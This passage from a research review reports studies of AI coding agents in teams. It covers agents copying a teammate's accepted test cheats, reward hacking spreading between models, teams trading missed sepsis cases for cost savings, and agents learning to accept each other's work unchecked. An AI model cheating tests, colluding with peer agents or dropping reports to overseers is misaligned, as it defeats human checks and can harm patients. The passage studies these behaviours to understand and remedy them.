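Seeing a cheat had a much larger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives permission and demonstrates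 a method, and that rejection removes only the permission.

Cheating could carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheating agents grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended on the task.

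Whether agents cheated also depended on the model. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

Reward training can teach one model to cheat in ways that other models then copy. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first taught single models facts about the testing software, then trained them on coding tasks with a grader that they could fool. The cheats spread to other models through shared code, memory and written plans. When given ten of one trained model's programs as examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of the programs it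 wrote, while GPT-5.5 almost never cheated. Review by the coder or a separate agent reduced cheating, but reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

Hu and colleagues derived when a rare cheat should spread along a chain of agents. If each agent sees k earlier programs that passed, the share of cheats among passing programs is multiplied at each step by about

k × θ / u

where θ is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among its examples, and u is the chance that it passes when it has seen none. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, cheating grows if u is 0.4 (a factor of 1.25) and shrinks if u is 0.8 (0.63). Capable agents dilute the cheats with honest solutions.

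### When safety is nobody's job

A team can also produce an unsafe result without any agent cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, again without training on a team reward. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients among the 100 in the test would alone cost $1,080 per patient.

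Teams tended to save money at the expense of patients. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, but only about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a shared problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, averaged across models, but only 4 points higher among runs with the same testing, discovery and attempted repair. This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because the researchers did not control these behaviours directly.

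Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the team's safety score by 26 points on average. Combining a lead with a written safety specification raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy. Group chat and mutual review did not help reliably. In a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were mostly smaller, and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well. All the models came from Anthropic.

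### What joint training could change

Joint training could make these problems worse. Copying a cheat that raises the team's score would earn every agent reward, which would increase θ in Hu and colleagues' formula. An honest warning that makes the team fail a test would lower the team's reward. But training could also make agents better at solving problems honestly, which would raise u, and it made peer review more common in Avalon-M1. A team reward could also counter diffusion of responsibility, since a coder would gain from repairing a teammate's module, but only if harm such as missed sepsis cases lowers the score.

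In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, two agents solve tasks and then check each other's work over ten episodes. An agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the message limit makes the log impossible to send, so the rules require agents to reject. The game gives 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. Since the partner is right about 87% of the time, accepting without checking earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting earns 1.3. Without any change to their weights, agents learned from this feedback to accept each other's work unchecked in 65% of episodes. Luo and colleagues also show that joint training can remove this habit if the reward targets it.

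Luo and colleagues then trained the agents with a different reward. A verdict based on the full log earned +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. Without the log, accepting earned −1 and rejecting earned 0. Agents also received separate credit for their own tasks. Unchecked mutual acceptance fell to 1% of episodes, although the agents still saw the misleading points, and success on their tasks barely changed (87.0% before, 86.5% after). A trained agent also rarely accepted without the log when its partner was untrained (8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent).

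Researchers could study Avalon-M1's problem by training three versions of one starting model on the same tasks with equal compute. One would work alone, one in teams with a shared reward, and one in teams that also earned reward for justified reports. All three would have a way to contact people outside during training. The researchers would test each version before and during training, both alone and in teams, on the oversight scenarios, Vaid's planted cheats and the sepsis task. They would also need to test harmless situations, because otherwise a model that reports everything would look perfect. Each version would need several training runs, since Avalon-M1's reporting of the doctored safety report nearly doubled within 20 training steps.

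If the model trained alone also stopped reporting, the team reward would not be the main cause. If only the team with the plain shared reward stopped, that would strongly support the insularity hypothesis, and rewarding justified reports would be a practical remedy.
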